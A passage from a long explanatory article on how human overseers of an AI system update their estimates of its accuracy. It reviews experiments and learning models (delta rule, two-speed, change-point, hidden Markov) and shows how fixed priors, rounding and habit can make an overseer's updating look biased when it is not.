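| Counts everything at half weight | +1 | −4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Counts successes fully, discounts the failure | +2 | −3 | +5 | 0.5 |
| Ignores successes, reacts to the failure | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0.5 |

The second overseer has Tom's fault in a milder form, and the third is slowly becoming too distrustful. All three still have the same slope because the calculation subtracts each person's average change. The second overseer's average is +1 and the third's is −1, and subtracting these leaves all three rows with +1 after each success and −4 after the failure. The subtraction is a sensible way to remove differences between people that are unrelated to the evidence, but here it also removes the drift that would reveal biased updating.

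A supervisor can avoid this by keeping the averages and calculating one slope for successes and another for failures. Separate slopes for each person are also worth calculating where the record is long enough. *Belief updating*, an experiment on financial decisions, found that on average people updated close to Bayes' rule, with no difference between good and bad news, but that individuals differed greatly.

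### Reports that do not move

In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that, besides the 67.3% of changes that were zero, about 9% were smaller than five percentage points. The recalculated slope was 0.494 across all reports, 0.719 in records where a participant had changed the estimate at least twice within a task, and 0.949 among only those reports that had changed.

The last figure is based only on reports that changed, and selecting reports this way can make someone who updates too little appear to update correctly. The figure therefore doesn't show that people either ignore an outcome or learn from it almost perfectly. Suppose an overseer sees two failures, each of which should lower her estimate by 4 points. Her private belief falls by only 2 points each time, and she doesn't move the slider until her belief is at least 4 points away from her last report. She reports no change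 after the first failure and a drop of 4 points after the second. Over both failures she has moved half as far as she should have, but if an analyst keeps only the report that changed, she appears to have moved exactly as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

Another overseer who dismissed the first failure and took full account of the second would have given the same two reports. Biswas and colleagues therefore treat 0.949 as a description of the reports, not as evidence that people learn almost perfectly when they learn at all.

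Flat reports are also easier to excuse after successes than after failures. If a fair learner expects 90% accuracy with a prior strength of 20, a success should raise her estimate by about half a point, which may not show on a slider marked in whole numbers. A failure should lower it by more than 4 points. A supervisor should therefore count flat reports separately for the two outcomes and worry mainly about those that follow failures.

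In the reanalysis, the odds that participants changed their reports were about 12% lower after the AI had been right than after it had been wrong, even when the outcome was equally far from what they expected. If anything, this is the reverse of Tom's fault. However, Biswas and colleagues point out that the difference could also arise because reports are coarse or because people near the top of the scale have little room to move up.

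Rounding could explain a large share of the flat reports. A fair learner who reported every small change would have left the estimate unchanged in about 5% of trials. A model in which people round their answers, with the coarseness of the rounding fitted separately for each participant and task, reproduced the number of flat reports almost exactly. But a model that flexible could probably match the number even if the real cause were something else.

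Some participants never changed their estimate in all 30 trials, and rounding is a less convincing explanation for them. They saw outcomes just as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates were about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy on average at the start of a task, and just as far away at the end. The other participants began about equally far off and finished 21 points away. But even someone who never moves the slider may have learned something and lost interest in reporting it. A supervisor could look for this by checking whether the person's reliance on the AI changes while their reported estimates stay the same.

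The researchers also compared 18 models of how reports might change over time, 13 of which could generate a whole series of reports from a starting belief. Among those 13, a model in which the estimate never changes best described 36% of the records. A model with different learning rates for successes and failures came second, with 26%, and ordinary Bayesian updating was best for less than 1%. The 26% includes people who overweight failures as well as people who underweight them, so we can't tell from it how common Tom's fault is. Ten trials are also too few to be sure which model suits a particular person.

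In this experiment, questionnaire scores for propensity to trust and AI literacy predicted people's initial beliefs, but not whose beliefs would stay the same after seeing outcomes. Confidence and need for cognition did not predict who would keep their beliefs either.

### Belief about the case and belief about the AI

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, people changed their minds even less often, but they were judging the ages of people in photographs. "DGP" stands for "data-generating process", here the process that produces an AI's recommendations. The researchers showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. An AI then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. Half of the participants received information about the AI's accuracy.

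The second answer was the same as the first in 78.6% of more than 60,000 pairs. Thirty-two participants, or 8.5%, never changed an answer, and another 80% changed some but fewer than half.

These answers were beliefs about the case, like a reviewer's belief that a particular dose is wrong, rather than beliefs about how often the AI is wrong. Participants never learned whether the AI had been right about a photograph, so they couldn't learn about its accuracy from outcomes. Only the 67.3% in the reanalysis comes from people who had just seen whether the AI was right, so it doesn't measure the same stubbornness as the 78.6% in this experiment.

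Leaving an answer alone was often reasonable. When participants were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their answers moved by less than one percentage point on average. When they thought there was at most a 10% chance that someone was over 21 and the AI disagreed, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. An overseer who is almost certain of her own judgment may therefore become much less certain when the AI contradicts her. In this experiment that would usually have helped, because the AI was right about 76% of the time, while participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time.

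Participants who rated the AI as more accurate gave its recommendations more weight, by about 3.4 percentage points for every 10 points of believed accuracy, and those who were more confident in their own first answers gave its recommendations less. But the researchers asked about the AI's accuracy only once, in an unpaid survey after the last photograph. Participants who had read at the start that the AI was right about 76% of the time estimated 68% on average, and those who had received no information estimated 67%. The informed participants may have doubted the 76% from the beginning, or they may have believed it and then lowered their estimate each time the AI disagreed with them. Asking them before the first photograph as well would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

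It is risky to fill such a gap by working backward from beliefs about cases. Participants who were very sure of an answer and barely moved when the AI contradicted them revised their next answer only 11% of the time, compared with 22% otherwise. But these events happen mostly to people who seldom revise anything. Adjusting for differences between participants and between cases reduced the difference to less than a percentage point, which could have been due to chance. The lower revision rate therefore doesn't show that the AI lost credibility by making what seemed an obvious mistake.

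### Sliders, payments and questionnaires

A slider from 0 to 100 lets a supervisor compare the answer directly with the AI's true accuracy, and each change in the answer with the change a fair learner would make. However, people have little reason to report small changes, which Biswas and colleagues list as a possible cause of the flat reports.

Researchers often try to solve this by paying people for accurate reports. Henckel, Menzies and colleagues (2021), in *Belief adjustment*, had 245 students judge which of two urns a computer had chosen. The students saw eight balls from the urn, one at a time, and gave a probability after each, and they did this seven times. At the end, the researchers picked one of each student's 56 answers at random and paid

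£18 − £18 × (answer − truth)²

where the truth is 1 if the urn was the one in question and 0 if it was the other. Someone who only cares about her average earnings does best under this rule by reporting exactly what she believes.

Students changed their answers only about half the time. When they did, they moved by about 80% of the Bayesian amount, and those who changed their answers less often tended to make larger changes. Many needed a lot of evidence before they moved at all, like an overseer who waits until her belief has drifted far enough to be worth reporting. An optional, unpaid counting task made students less likely to update and made their changes smaller, so a distracted reviewer's reports may well change less than they would if she were focused.

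Students changed their reports more often than the participants who worked with the simulated AI, perhaps because the students were paid. But a ball drawn from an urn with a known mixture is much clearer evidence than one more grammar answer, and that could explain the difference instead. The participants who judged photographs were also paid for accuracy, and they left most of their answers unchanged.

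One reason may be that a payment rule of this kind barely penalizes small inaccuracies. If a student's belief has fallen from 80% to 75% and she leaves her answer at 80%, she loses 4.5 pence on average, and only if the researchers happen to pick that answer. Failing to report a 20-point change would cost her 72 pence. The payment therefore gives people a reason to report large changes but very little reason to report small ones, which are the changes most likely to be missed when someone repeats the same answer.

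The rule also gives people who dislike risk a reason to move their answers toward 50%, because that protects them from a large loss. Henckel and colleagues used a separate set of questions to estimate each student's attitude to risk and correct for it. In the photograph experiment, accuracy determined the chance of winning a fixed $6 bonus, which in theory removes that reason. The researchers told participants only that honest answers would give them the best chance of winning, because earlier work had found that detailed explanations of the rule can make answers less truthful.

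A hospital could pay reviewers in a similar way by scoring each estimate against whether the next summary is correct. It could also pay for the hypothetical answers by scoring whichever one matches what happened. Both methods would require someone to check the summaries independently. But a reviewer who reports to her own manager may care less about money than about an assurance that a low opinion of the AI will not count against her.

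Trust questionnaires are quicker, and a hospital can use them before a reviewer has seen the system. They ask how far people agree with statements such as "I trust the system", usually on a scale from 1 to 5. A reviewer who answers 4 may expect the AI to be right 70% of the time or 95%, so if the AI is right 85% of the time, nobody can tell whether a 4 is too high. A questionnaire can therefore help predict who will start with high expectations, as the propensity scale did, but it cannot show that those expectations are too high. Repeating it after every outcome doesn't solve the problem, because Bayes' rule doesn't specify how far a 4 should fall after an error.

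## Fitting learning models to an overseer's record

A supervisor who asks a reviewer for an estimate after every outcome will have a record of the AI's successes and failures alongside the reviewer's estimates. Reading through it may be enough to spot someone like Tom, whose opinion of the AI never falls. But most records are messier, and it is hard to tell by eye whether the estimates started too high or moved too little.

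A learning model summarizes the record in a few numbers, called parameters, such as the starting belief and the speed of learning. It is a formula that predicts each estimate from these parameters and the outcomes so far. To fit the model, the supervisor uses a computer to search for the parameter values whose predictions come closest to the reviewer's reported estimates.

### The delta rule

One of the simplest learning models is the delta rule:

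new belief = old belief + learning rate × (outcome − old belief)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The part in parentheses is the surprise, which psychologists call the prediction error.

Suppose two reviewers both believe the AI is right 90% of the time, then see it fail five times in a row. One has a learning rate of 0.10 and the other 0.02. The last column of the table shows a third reviewer, who follows Bayes' rule but has a firm prior.

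| Failures seen | Learning rate 0.10 | Learning rate 0.02 | Fair learner, prior strength 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

In the delta rule, the starting belief represents the mean of the prior, and the learning rate represents how strongly the overseer updates. A fit to Maria's record should give a high starting belief and an ordinary learning rate. A reviewer who starts with a fair estimate but barely reacts to evidence would have an accurate starting belief and a low learning rate.

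The strength of the prior has no parameter of its own, so the last two columns are almost the same. A fair learner with a prior strength of 49 closes 1/50 of the gap after the first outcome, which is a learning rate of 0.02. A low rate in a short record may therefore mean either conservative updating or a firm prior, and answers to hypothetical questions can help the supervisor tell which.

A long record helps a little, because a fair learner's rate shrinks as outcomes accumulate, while the delta rule's stays the same. After 100 outcomes, the starting belief still makes up about a third of the fair learner's estimate, but only 13% of the estimate of someone with a constant rate of 0.02. With a constant rate of 0.10, the starting belief makes up only 12% after 20 outcomes, so an optimistic start soon has little effect.

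A constant rate also makes the order of outcomes matter, because it gives recent outcomes more weight than old ones. Suppose a reviewer with a rate of 0.10 starts at 0.75 and sees 14 successes and 6 failures. She ends at 0.50 if the failures come last and at 0.86 if they come first. A reviewer who discounts failures only once he thinks well of the AI instead ends higher when the successes come first. An order effect is therefore a sign of confirmatory bias only if early successes lead to the higher final estimate.

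Researchers still estimate trust with models closely related to the delta rule. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fits models of this general kind to individual supervisors of an autonomous system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests several ways to estimate how much users trust an AI assistant, including a running score that rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong. The score starts at the same neutral value for everyone, so it cannot represent a user who begins by trusting the AI too much.

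### Separate rates for successes and failures

A single learning rate cannot describe Tom, who learns from successes but not from failures. The usual remedy is to give the model two rates:

after a success: new belief = old belief + success rate × (1 − old belief)

after a failure: new belief = old belief − failure rate × old belief

Tom's record would give a failure rate of zero. A less extreme overseer might have a success rate of 0.10 and a failure rate of 0.02. If the AI is right 70% of the time, their belief will eventually hover around 0.92, the same figure that overseer B reached by giving each failure a fifth of its weight. The long-run formula is the same as for B, with the two rates in place of the two weights.

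Failures surprise a trusting overseer more than successes do, so the supervisor has to compare her learning rates, not the sizes of her belief changes. An overseer with a belief of 0.90 who drops by 0.03 after a failure and rises by 0.01 after a success may look alert to failures, but she is giving them a third of the weight she gives successes.

Unequal fitted learning rates don't prove bias either. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated learners choosing between two options. Their learning rates for successes and failures were always equal and shrank with experience, but when Godara fitted constant rates to their choices, the fitted rates were unequal.

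### What other models can express

Several other models start from different ideas about how people learn. The table lists which of their parameters describe the prior and which describe updating.

| Model | Prior | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule | Starting belief | One learning rate |
| Delta rule with separate rates | Starting belief | A rate for successes and a rate for failures |
| Beta model with separate gains | Imagined successes and failures, which give both mean and strength | A gain for successes and a gain for failures |
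| Two-speed delta rule | Starting belief | A slow rate, a fast rate and a threshold for switching |
| Change-point model | Imagined successes and failures | The amount of evidence needed to discard the old estimate |
| Hidden-state model | Chance of starting in each state of trust | Chance of moving between states after each outcome |

Guo and Yang's formula for where a belief settles comes from the Beta model with separate gains. In this model, each success adds one amount to the tally of successes, and each failure adds another amount to the tally of failures. Unlike the delta rule, the model has a parameter for prior strength, and the belief it describes becomes steadier with experience. It can therefore represent someone who starts with a firm prior and also underweights failures.

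The fit can separate prior strength from the overall size of the gains only with an extra assumption. Guo and Yang assume that the scatter in a person's ratings reflects how unsure the person is. A reviewer who moves the slider carelessly would then appear to have a weak prior.

Their 2020 study is dated, since it used simulated drones that gave simple alerts, but it helps show how often to ask people for trust ratings. They predicted each participant's trust from the drones' performance, the data of the other 38 participants, the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. It rose to 0.085 when the model used only every 25th later rating, and fell to 0.059 when it used every second one. A hospital that fits a model to its reviewers might therefore be able to ask for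 estimates fairly seldom after an initial period. However, the model did poorly for some people, including those whose trust swung widely throughout and four who almost always reported very low trust.

The two-speed delta rule describes people who react sharply to a run of surprises but otherwise learn slowly. In this model, a person keeps two running estimates, which start at the same value and follow the delta rule at different learning rates. The person reports the fast estimate when the two differ by more than a threshold, and the slow one otherwise.

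For example, suppose a reviewer starts with an estimate of 0.90 and has a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.31. After one failure, the slow estimate is 0.87 and the fast one is 0.59. They differ by less than the threshold, so she reports 0.87. After a second failure, the fast estimate drops to 0.38 and the gap exceeds the threshold, so she reports 0.38. One success then brings the gap back below the threshold, and she reports the slow estimate again, now 0.85. A supervisor who asked her only after the second failure would think she had lost faith in the AI, while one who asked for a single summary after the success would think she had hardly noticed the failures.

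Change-point models go further and let a person discard old evidence altogether. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* gives the example of a stock whose average price jumps from $10 to $20 after a court case. A delta rule with a fixed learning rate predicts the price accurately before the jump but badly just after it, because it is still averaging in the old prices. Someone who realizes the change is permanent will predict better by ignoring those prices. An overseer faces the same problem when the hospital installs a new version of the AI. A change-point model can represent Tom's one good excuse, that an error came from software the hospital has since replaced, as a sensible response to change rather than a tendency to give failures too little weight.

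In the best-known model of this type, by Gallistel and colleagues, people keep their estimate until the evidence suggests that it is wrong, and then revise it in one step. They can also decide later that the quantity they were estimating hadn't changed after all. Estimates that stay flat and then jump would fit this model, but they can also come from the way the question is asked. In their study, the slider began at the participant's previous answer, so leaving it there took no effort. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Probability estimation*, later work by Forsgren and colleagues found that accurate stepwise updating depends on how people respond and on what they know about the task beforehand. Resetting the slider before each question removes the temptation to keep the previous answer, though answers may then drift toward the slider's starting position.

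### Models that work from reliance alone

All of these models require the overseer to report beliefs. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed how to do without such reports. They recruited 245 people online, and each judged whether the people in 20 personal profiles earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI made a recommendation for each profile and was right for 15 of the 20. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and immediately learned whether their answer was correct.

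The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person is always in one of a few states that cannot be observed directly. Its first part represents the prior and gives the chance of starting in each state, based on the person's background and the first task. The second represents updating and gives the chance of moving between states after each outcome. The third represents reliance and gives the chance of accepting a recommendation in each state. A version with three states (low, medium and high trust) worked best.

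The model predicted individual decisions better than several alternatives, including one in which people weigh the costs and benefits of accepting. It predicted less well when the researchers removed either feedback's effect on trust or its direct effect on reliance. An error may therefore make someone reject the next recommendation without changing how much they trust the AI. People in the high-trust state were about 15 percentage points less likely to stay there after accepting a wrong recommendation than after accepting a right one. Trust was slightly more stable when mistakes had worse consequences.

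Li and colleagues labeled the states by how often people in them accepted recommendations, so "high trust" means only that people usually accept. This is a weakness for diagnosing an overseer. A reviewer who signs everything because she is in a hurry would appear to be in the high-trust state, whatever she believed. The model is a useful early attempt to link trust to behavior, and signatures are easy to collect, but a supervisor would still have to ask some reviewers what they believe to find out what the states mean.

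### Comparing the models on the same people

Strickland and colleagues compared seven learning models and a baseline in which people never update. Four of the models were the delta rule, the two-speed rule, the change-point model and a static Bayesian model, which is the fair benchmark for an AI whose accuracy never changes. The other three assume that people consult particular memories. In one, people recall a single past outcome, usually a recent one. In another, they use either the latest outcome or the average of all outcomes so far. In the third, they recall what happened after similar runs of successes and failures.

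The data came from three experiments that Hutchinson and colleagues ran with 240 students. Each student identified ships on a map, received advice from an automated aid, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer. After each ship, the student estimated the probability that the aid would be right about the next one. The first experiment had 120 ships and the others had 160.

The aid's accuracy changed without warning in seven of the eight conditions. In the first experiment it was 90% or 60% for the first 40 ships and 75% afterward. In the second it stayed at 75% for one group and switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships for the other two. In the third it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then recovered.

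Strickland and colleagues fitted every model to each student separately and scored it with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards accurate predictions and penalizes extra parameters. The two-speed rule had the best total score in seven of the eight conditions. It also came first in the eighth once the researchers left out one student with an unusual pattern of answers. The ordinary delta rule was second in five conditions. Because it has only one learning rate, a low rate underestimated how strongly students reacted to the latest outcome, and a high rate overestimated how quickly they learned over the longer term.

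The static Bayesian model did poorly. One model was clearly better than all the others for 83% of students, and the static Bayesian model was the best for 0% to 9% of them, depending on the condition. It gives every past outcome the same weight, whereas the students gave recent ones more. Recent outcomes are more informative when accuracy keeps changing, and even the students whose aid stayed 75% accurate had no way to know that it would, so the extra weight does not show that they reasoned badly. A supervisor who uses the static model as a benchmark may therefore find departures from it that have nothing to do with excusing errors.

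The no-updating baseline best described between 7% and 47% of the clearly classified students, depending on the condition. The highest figure came from the group where the aid's accuracy dropped only from 90% to 70%. The researchers had told these students that the aid had been 90% accurate in the past. It was right 85% of the time over the whole experiment, so a student who always answered 90% would have been only 5 points too high on average. Some students who seemed not to learn could therefore have been reasonably trusting a good briefing. The researchers had excluded 20 other students who seemed not to take the estimates seriously, but some of those who remained may not have been trying either.

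The later reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues suggests that people differ fairly consistently across tasks in whether their reports change, though not necessarily in whether they learn. Among participants whose estimates showed updating on two of the three tasks, the no-updating model best described the third in 11% of cases. Among those who appeared not to update on two tasks, it best described the third in 82% of cases.

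### What the fitted starting beliefs mean

The fitted parameters of the two-speed rule show why it helps to ask for the prior directly. Hutchinson and colleagues first asked students for an estimate after the first ship, so the students' starting belief had to be inferred by fitting the model. In the first experiment, the average starting belief was 0.78 in the group whose aid began at 90% accuracy and 0.58 in the group whose aid began at 60%. The students had not yet seen the aid perform, so there was no obvious reason for the groups to differ by 20 points. Strickland and colleagues found that the model slightly exaggerated the difference between the groups at the first ship. The fitted prior probably includes some of what the students learned early on.

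In an overseer's record, the same mistake would make a fast learner who saw a few early successes look like someone who was optimistic from the start. Biswas and colleagues avoided it by asking participants for their belief before each task and using that belief as the models' starting point.

In the third experiment, students had heard that the aid was 90% accurate, and the average starting beliefs were between 0.77 and 0.84. The students apparently believed most of the claim but allowed for some exaggeration, although the same uncertainty applies to these figures.

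Strickland and colleagues did not include a model with separate rates for successes and failures, so their comparison cannot show how many students had Tom's fault. Biswas and colleagues included one but left out the two-speed rule. Each comparison therefore omits the learning model that did best in the other. The two models may also be hard to tell apart. When people think highly of an AI, failures surprise them much more than successes do, so it is usually a failure that triggers the fast estimate. Someone who follows the two-speed rule could then appear to have a higher learning rate for failures.

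Neither comparison includes a model of how people act on their beliefs. Strickland and colleagues suggest using the learned estimate as an input to a model of how people accumulate evidence for a decision, which is related to the drift diffusion model. A higher opinion of the automation would then make people more likely to agree with it.

### When confidence means the opposite

A newer experiment, Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), comes closest to separating the two faults. In it, 200 people each completed 50 trials. On each trial, participants watched colored dots move for one second. They then received an AI's judgment of which color had the most dots, along with its confidence from 0% to 100%. Participants judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately and earned one cent for each correct judgment. Each color actually had the same number of dots, so participants could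 do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

The AI was right half the time in all four conditions. In the standard condition, it was probably right when its stated confidence was above 50% and probably wrong when it was below. In the overconfident condition, it was probably right only when its stated confidence was above 75%, and in the underconfident condition, the threshold was 25%. In the reversed condition, it was probably right when its confidence was low and probably wrong when its confidence was high.

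Li and Steyvers modeled the judgments with a straight line on the scale of log odds:

log odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers the belief whatever the AI's confidence. Confidence sensitivity, w, is how much the person reads into the AI's stated confidence. If w is positive, higher confidence makes the person think that the AI is more likely to be right, and if w is negative, it makes them think the opposite. After each trial, both values change in proportion to the surprise:

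new b = old b + learning rate × surprise

new w = old w + learning rate × surprise × log odds of stated confidence

The surprise is the outcome minus the believed accuracy, as in the delta rule. The two values, b and w, each have one learning rate for when the AI is right and another for when it is wrong. The model therefore has six parameters per person, two starting values for the prior and four learning rates for updating.

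The average starting value of b was 0.60. When the AI states 50% confidence, its log odds are zero and w has no effect, so people initially believed the AI was right about 65% of the time when it said 50%. The true figure was 50% in the standard and reversed conditions. The average starting value of w was 0.69, so people also expected the AI to be more accurate when it was more confident. These starting beliefs are estimates from the model, because nobody asked participants for them.

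Most people learned quickly. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, the share of correct judgments rose from 62% to 86% in the standard condition, from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. People also accepted fewer of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, the equivalent of missed errors, with the share falling from 62% at first to 19% by the end.

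In the reversed condition, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and people still accepted 35% of wrong answers at the end. These averages combine learners and non-learners. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 trials correctly. In the reversed condition, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions.

Learners and non-learners began with similar beliefs, including that high confidence meant high accuracy, but learners revised that last belief faster. When the AI was right, the learning rate for confidence sensitivity (w) was 0.14 among learners and 0.04 among non-learners. When it was wrong, the rates were 0.50 and 0.015. If the AI states 70% confidence, someone with the average starting beliefs thinks it 77% likely to be right. If it then turns out to be wrong, that one error lowers w from 0.69 to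 0.37 at the learners' rate, but only to 0.68 at the non-learners' rate.

This is a clear failure of updating. Everyone had to overcome the same wrong idea, and a better estimate of the AI's overall accuracy would not have helped, because that accuracy was 50% in every condition. The groups also had similar learning rates for baseline trust, so the non-learners were not simply slow to learn everything.

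The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Li and Steyvers sorted people by how well they did at the end, so the learners were bound to have higher learning rates. The lack of a difference in starting beliefs is more informative, but their method pulls uncertain individual estimates toward the average, which could hide a modest difference. Inattention cannot explain most of the failures. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, so careless participants should have been about as common in the other three conditions, where fewer than 15% failed.

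The non-learners, however, did not share Tom's fault of keeping a flattering opinion of the AI by dismissing its errors. By the end, their average w was 0.01, which means that they had given up the wrong idea and no longer treated confidence as a sign of anything. But they had not found the right idea, as the learners had, whose average w reached −2.15.

The other conditions show that giving successes and failures different weight can be sensible. With the overconfident AI, people's baseline trust changed faster after errors (a rate of 0.46) than after successes (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed faster after successes (0.51) than after errors (0.14). In both cases people gave more weight to the more informative outcomes, and their judgments improved. A supervisor who finds that a reviewer learns faster from successes should check whether the reviewer's estimates are moving away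 from the AI's true accuracy before calling this a bias.

### From fifty trials to a working overseer

The experiment by Li and Steyvers took most people about nine minutes, and they note that participants received immediate feedback, completed only one session and could not check the AI's answer themselves. Oversight differs in each of these ways. A reviewer can compare the summary with the letter and catch a wrong dose even if she has learned nothing about the AI. But she may hear about an error weeks later or never. The 44% is therefore weak evidence of how many hospital reviewers would fail to learn. The findings more likely to carry over are that people with the same expectations can learn from the same errors at very different speeds, and that even instant feedback does not make everyone learn.

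Trust may also fail to follow an automated system's performance when feedback is immediate. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback on how well they did with automation whose reliability changed. Their trust depended on its initial reliability but did not follow the later changes, though they may have noticed more than their trust ratings show.

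A more basic obstacle to fitting these models in the workplace is that errors are rare. Li and Steyvers' participants each saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials. An AI that gets 95% of summaries right will make two or three errors in 50, and a reviewer may not hear of all of them. The estimated learning rate for successes might then rest on nearly 50 outcomes, and the one for failures, which matters more for missed errors, on two. To collect 20 failures, the hospital would have to check about 400 summaries and tell the reviewer every result. By then, the hospital might have installed a new version of the AI, and the reviewer would have good reason to give the early failures less weight.

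## Checking that the diagnosis is not an artefact

Suppose a model fitted to the hospital's long record of a reviewer's estimates gives her a lower learning rate for failures than for successes. Her supervisor should check whether the same method would give that result for someone who doesn't excuse the AI's errors before anyone tells her that she does. A mistaken assumption in one part of a model can distort the learning rates in another.

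### A starting belief fixed at the wrong value

Many studies of learning set everyone's starting belief to the same neutral value, assuming that its effect fades after enough trials. Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, tested how this choice affects the learning rates.

In their first experiment, 27 people chose between two symbols, 32 times per pair. Each choice won 10 points or nothing in the gain condition, and lost 10 points or nothing in the loss condition. The researchers fitted the delta rule with one rate for better-than-expected outcomes and another for worse-than-expected ones. When they fixed the starting belief midway between the two possible outcomes, the rates did not differ detectably in either condition. When they estimated each person's starting belief instead, worse-than-expected outcomes clearly had more weight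 in both conditions. This second model also fitted the choices better.

In the second experiment, 29 people chose between two slot machines whose odds drifted over 100 trials. The experiment added a condition in which each choice either won or lost points. Fitting the model with a free starting belief revealed greater weight on bad outcomes in all three conditions, but fitting the model with a fixed starting belief did not reveal it in the gain condition.

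People's true learning rates are unknown, so real choices cannot show which model is right. Ni and colleagues therefore simulated people with known rates, combining five starting beliefs with seven pairs of learning rates. The model with a free start recovered these settings well, but the model with a fixed start was systematically wrong. It underestimated the learning rate for successes and overestimated the one for failures when simulated people started above the neutral value, and it made the opposite errors when they started below it.

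Suppose a reviewer can choose between two AI tools, expects each to be right 90% of the time, and has a learning rate of 0.20 for both successes and failures. A first success would raise her estimate for the tool she chose by 2 points, and a first failure would lower it by 18. An analyst who assumes she started at 50% would think either outcome differed from her expectation by 50 points. To explain the changes in her estimate, he would need a learning rate of 0.04 for successes and 0.36 for failures. She would therefore seem to overreact to failures, even though her learning rates are equal.

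This error can also hide a real discounting of failures. If her updating rate for failures were only 0.04, a failure would lower her opinion by 3.6 points, and the analyst would infer a rate of 0.07. That is still higher than the 0.04 he infers for successes, although she actually gives failures a fifth of the weight she gives successes.

The direction of the error depends on the kind of record. Choices between two tools show only which one Maria prefers, so a high opinion of both affects the record only by changing how much each outcome surprises her. Estimates of a single AI show how high her opinion is. Suppose she starts at 90% with a learning rate of 0.10, and reports 91% after a success and then 82% after a failure. An analyst who assumes she started at 50% needs a learning rate of 0.82 for successes to explain the first report, but only 0.10 for failures to explain the second. Maria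 then seems to discount failures as Tom does, although she learns equally from both outcomes. A record of which summaries she accepts from a single AI can mislead in the same way, because an analyst who assumes a neutral start can explain her early trust only by fast learning from successes.

The best remedy is to ask for her belief before the first output and use it as the model's starting value, which is more reliable than estimating that value from the record. In the gain condition of the slot-machine experiment, the average fitted starting belief was 0.009, as if people had expected to win less than once in a hundred tries. Ni and colleagues suggest that such low values could reflect pessimism or weak motivation. A habit of repeating choices, which none of the models included, could also partly explain them, because someone who expects nothing will tend to stay with whichever machine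 pays first.

Comparisons between people depended less on the choice of model. People's learning rates under the two models had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. A supervisor who assumed the wrong starting expectation might still be able to tell which of ten reviewers reacts most to failures, but not whether that reviewer gives failures more weight than successes.

Priors can also make people seem to respond unequally to good and bad news when they report their beliefs directly. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, asked people to revise their estimates of various risks after receiving new information. Priors could explain the apparent asymmetry in estimates for the general population, but an asymmetry remained when people estimated their own risk. Critics have disputed this remaining asymmetry, and Garrett and Sharot (2017),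 in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the critics' methods were flawed. An AI's error rate is more like a population risk than a personal one, so a supervisor should consider priors first when a reviewer's updating looks biased, unless the reviewer has a personal stake in the AI's success.

### Habits that look like discounted failures

A reviewer who has signed hundreds of summaries may keep signing out of habit, whatever she has learned about the AI. In a simple learning model, people repeat choices that turned out well and reconsider choices that turned out badly. If she repeats both kinds of choice, the model can match her record only by giving bad outcomes a low learning rate.

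Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, had 143 people choose between symbols online. In a model without habit, people appeared to learn faster from good outcomes than from bad ones. This difference disappeared when the model included a tendency to repeat choices based on the last several choices. Basing that tendency on only the last choice did not remove the difference.

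The researchers then reanalyzed two published datasets. The first came from two separate groups of 20 people. Among those who saw only the result of the option they chose, faster learning from good outcomes disappeared. Among those who also saw the result of the other option, the bias toward outcomes that confirmed their choice remained but was weaker. In the second dataset, people had learned faster from bad outcomes, and the reanalysis found this too.

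Later work suggests that habit explains only part of the asymmetry. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reanalyzed nine experiments with 363 people. Accounting for habit shrank the bias, but the bias remained in most of the experiments and in the combined data.

Even a model that includes habit can overstate unequal learning. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, simulated people who had habits but learned equally from good and bad outcomes, then fitted a model that allowed for both habit and unequal learning. In the fitted model, some of the habit still appeared as unequal learning. In one common task, this false asymmetry disappeared only after about 7,000 choices per person, while the experiments they examined usually had 200 to 400.

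They therefore propose a different test. The analyst fits each person's record with a model that includes habit but has equal learning rates, then simulates many new records from it. Fitting the full model to these simulated records shows how much asymmetry the fitting produces when the learning rates are equal. Asymmetry in the real data counts as evidence only if it is larger than that. Five of the ten experiments they examined passed this test, as did the ten combined.

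A hospital can avoid much of the problem by asking reviewers how much they trust the AI, because a reviewer who signs out of habit can still report that her opinion of it has fallen. Reports can become habitual too, but a reviewer who leaves her rating unchanged out of habit will do so after the AI's successes as well as its failures.

### Beliefs with no room to rise

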